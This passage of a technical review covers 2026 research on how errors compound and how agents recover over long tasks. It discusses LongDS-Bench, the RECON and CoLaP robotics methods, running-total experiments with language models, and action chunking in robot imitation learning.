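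These figures cannot give a recovery rate, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent made a mistake, fixed it and succeeded. Kwa and colleagues also read failed runs, and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. Persistent errors still occur, however. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis over many turns, and attributes between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of failures to problems specific to long tasks. The most common of these problems is a wrong intermediate result that carries over into later turns.

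### Recovery in simulated robots

In robotics, researchers can push a robot off course and see whether it returns. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Beyond Conservatism* to decide what a robot should practise. Their method, RECON, trains a main policy to imitate an expert and a separate explorer to collect experience. The explorer looks for unfamiliar states from which the main policy should be able to return to expert-like behaviour. RECON estimates this by simulating the main policy's next five steps in a learned model of the environment.

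In the simulated maze PointMaze, Chen and colleagues compared such predictions with whether the robot returned close to the expert's path within 15 steps. Looking further ahead made the predictions more accurate. The comparison measures how well the method distinguishes recoverable states from others, not how often a robot recovers.

The effect on success is easier to interpret. The table compares RECON with CMIL, which trains the deployed policy with the same objective and the same amount of real experience but has no explorer. The figures are averages over three training runs.

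| PointMaze condition | CMIL | RECON |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41% | 100% |
| Random noise in the actions | 42% | 99% |
| Delayed actions | 30% | 100% |
| Sudden pushes and altered dynamics | 16% | 47% |

Both methods were tested in the same maze, so most of CMIL's failures under normal conditions came from its policy and not from states without an exit. As with the recoverability parameter μ, how much harm a mistake does depends on which policy acts afterwards. The gains did not extend to a drawer-opening task with pushes and altered dynamics, where success fell from 100% to 93%.

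*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that no policy can undo. In its introductory example, an agent can cross thin ice to its goal in 10 time steps or take a detour of 20. The ice breaks with probability 0.5, leaving the agent stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better. Crossing would be better if the risk were below 25%, or below 5.3% in a 200-step episode, where a fall wastes more time.

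An ordinary planner can miss this risk for two reasons. It predicts a single average outcome, which may look like neither a safe crossing nor a fall. It also scores a plan by how close the agent ends up to the goal, and an agent under the ice may be very close. CoLaP instead samples eight possible futures for each plan and scores them by the estimated time to reach the goal. This estimate is asymmetric, so it can be one step for falling in and very long for getting out. CoLaP learns this from recordings without failure labels, since no recorded agent ever gets out.

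Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, seven of them with irreversible outcomes, using 200 episodes per task. It succeeded in 66.8% of episodes on average, compared with 45.4% for the published planner that uses the same learned model. On four tasks where a simpler version of the planner almost never failed when the hazard was switched off, CoLaP succeeded in 91.4% of episodes. That rate fell to 63.4% when ordinary distance replaced its estimate of the time to the goal, and to 70.1% when it used one predicted future instead of eight.

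CoLaP did worse on the three manipulation tasks. When the robot had to push a block around a pit, CoLaP succeeded in 13.5% of episodes, while the published planner pushed the block straight across and succeeded in 37.5%. The safe route was too long for CoLaP's planning horizon, so detecting the danger did not help it find a way around. The designers built absorbing failures into these tasks, so the results show how much planning for them matters, not how common they are in practice.

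### Does one error make the next likelier?

Errors can also make further errors more likely. If the first error ruins the task, this does not change the success probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the probability of making no errors. It matters when an agent can still recover or earn reward after a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers. On each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the most successful model in this experiment, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

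Accuracy on individual turns also fell over time. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total, so the decline was not just an old error carrying forward. To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models stayed almost perfect, but smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, including those with more than 200 billion parameters.

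The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring to their previous answers, which may explain this stability. Removing the earlier turns from the input also reduced the effect in models without such reasoning.

In a separate test, reasoning models had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude-4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would leave about 1 error uncorrected in every 10,000 steps.

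*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) follows up this work by measuring the same Qwen3 models' error rates on trivial steps. The models made no errors in a counter that they wrote out explicitly. However, in an experiment it cites by Pai and Xian (2026), with 196 dependent tool calls, models lost count when they tracked the round number only implicitly.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that, in written reasoning, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error, or 2.9 times as high. Some of this difference could arise without feedback, because errors cluster where a problem is hard. The experiments in which Sinha and colleagues replaced the histories are stronger evidence of cause and effect. About nine in ten steps after an error contained no new error, but a correct step added to a wrong total still leaves the total wrong.

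### Robots that act without looking

Robots that learn by imitation often use action chunking, in which they commit to several actions before taking a new observation. Simchowitz and colleagues considered it as a remedy for exponential error growth. The standard explanation for its success is that it limits feedback between errors.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested a different explanation for why committing to several actions at a time helps a policy. People who demonstrate a task pause, repeat movements and follow plans that depend on what they did earlier. A policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of how long it has been pausing. Committing to several actions would help it get through the pause, even if errors did not compound.

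They trained policies to predict 15 actions at a time and varied how many the robot carried out before looking again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. With demonstrations from a program whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, looking again after every action worked best. On a furniture-assembly task, adding human-like pauses and repetitions to the program made an intermediate number best again.

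Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding errors directly on the furniture task. With 100 demonstrations from the simple program, carrying out four actions at a time worked best, so compounding errors probably mattered when data were scarce. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions to carry out at a time changed only slightly. Three rounds of a variant of DAgger, each with 40 expert corrections, fixed basic failures such as missed insertions but also had little effect on the best number of actions.

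Many of the remaining failures were loops. A robot would line up a table leg again and again without picking it up, until time ran out. It had broken nothing and could still have completed the task, but its policy kept it in the loop, as an absorbing state would. Longer memory helped. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations that included pauses and repetitions, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and took a new observation after fewer than four actions reached 93.2% success. The best policy with two frames reached 90.6%, and it needed to carry out six actions between observations.
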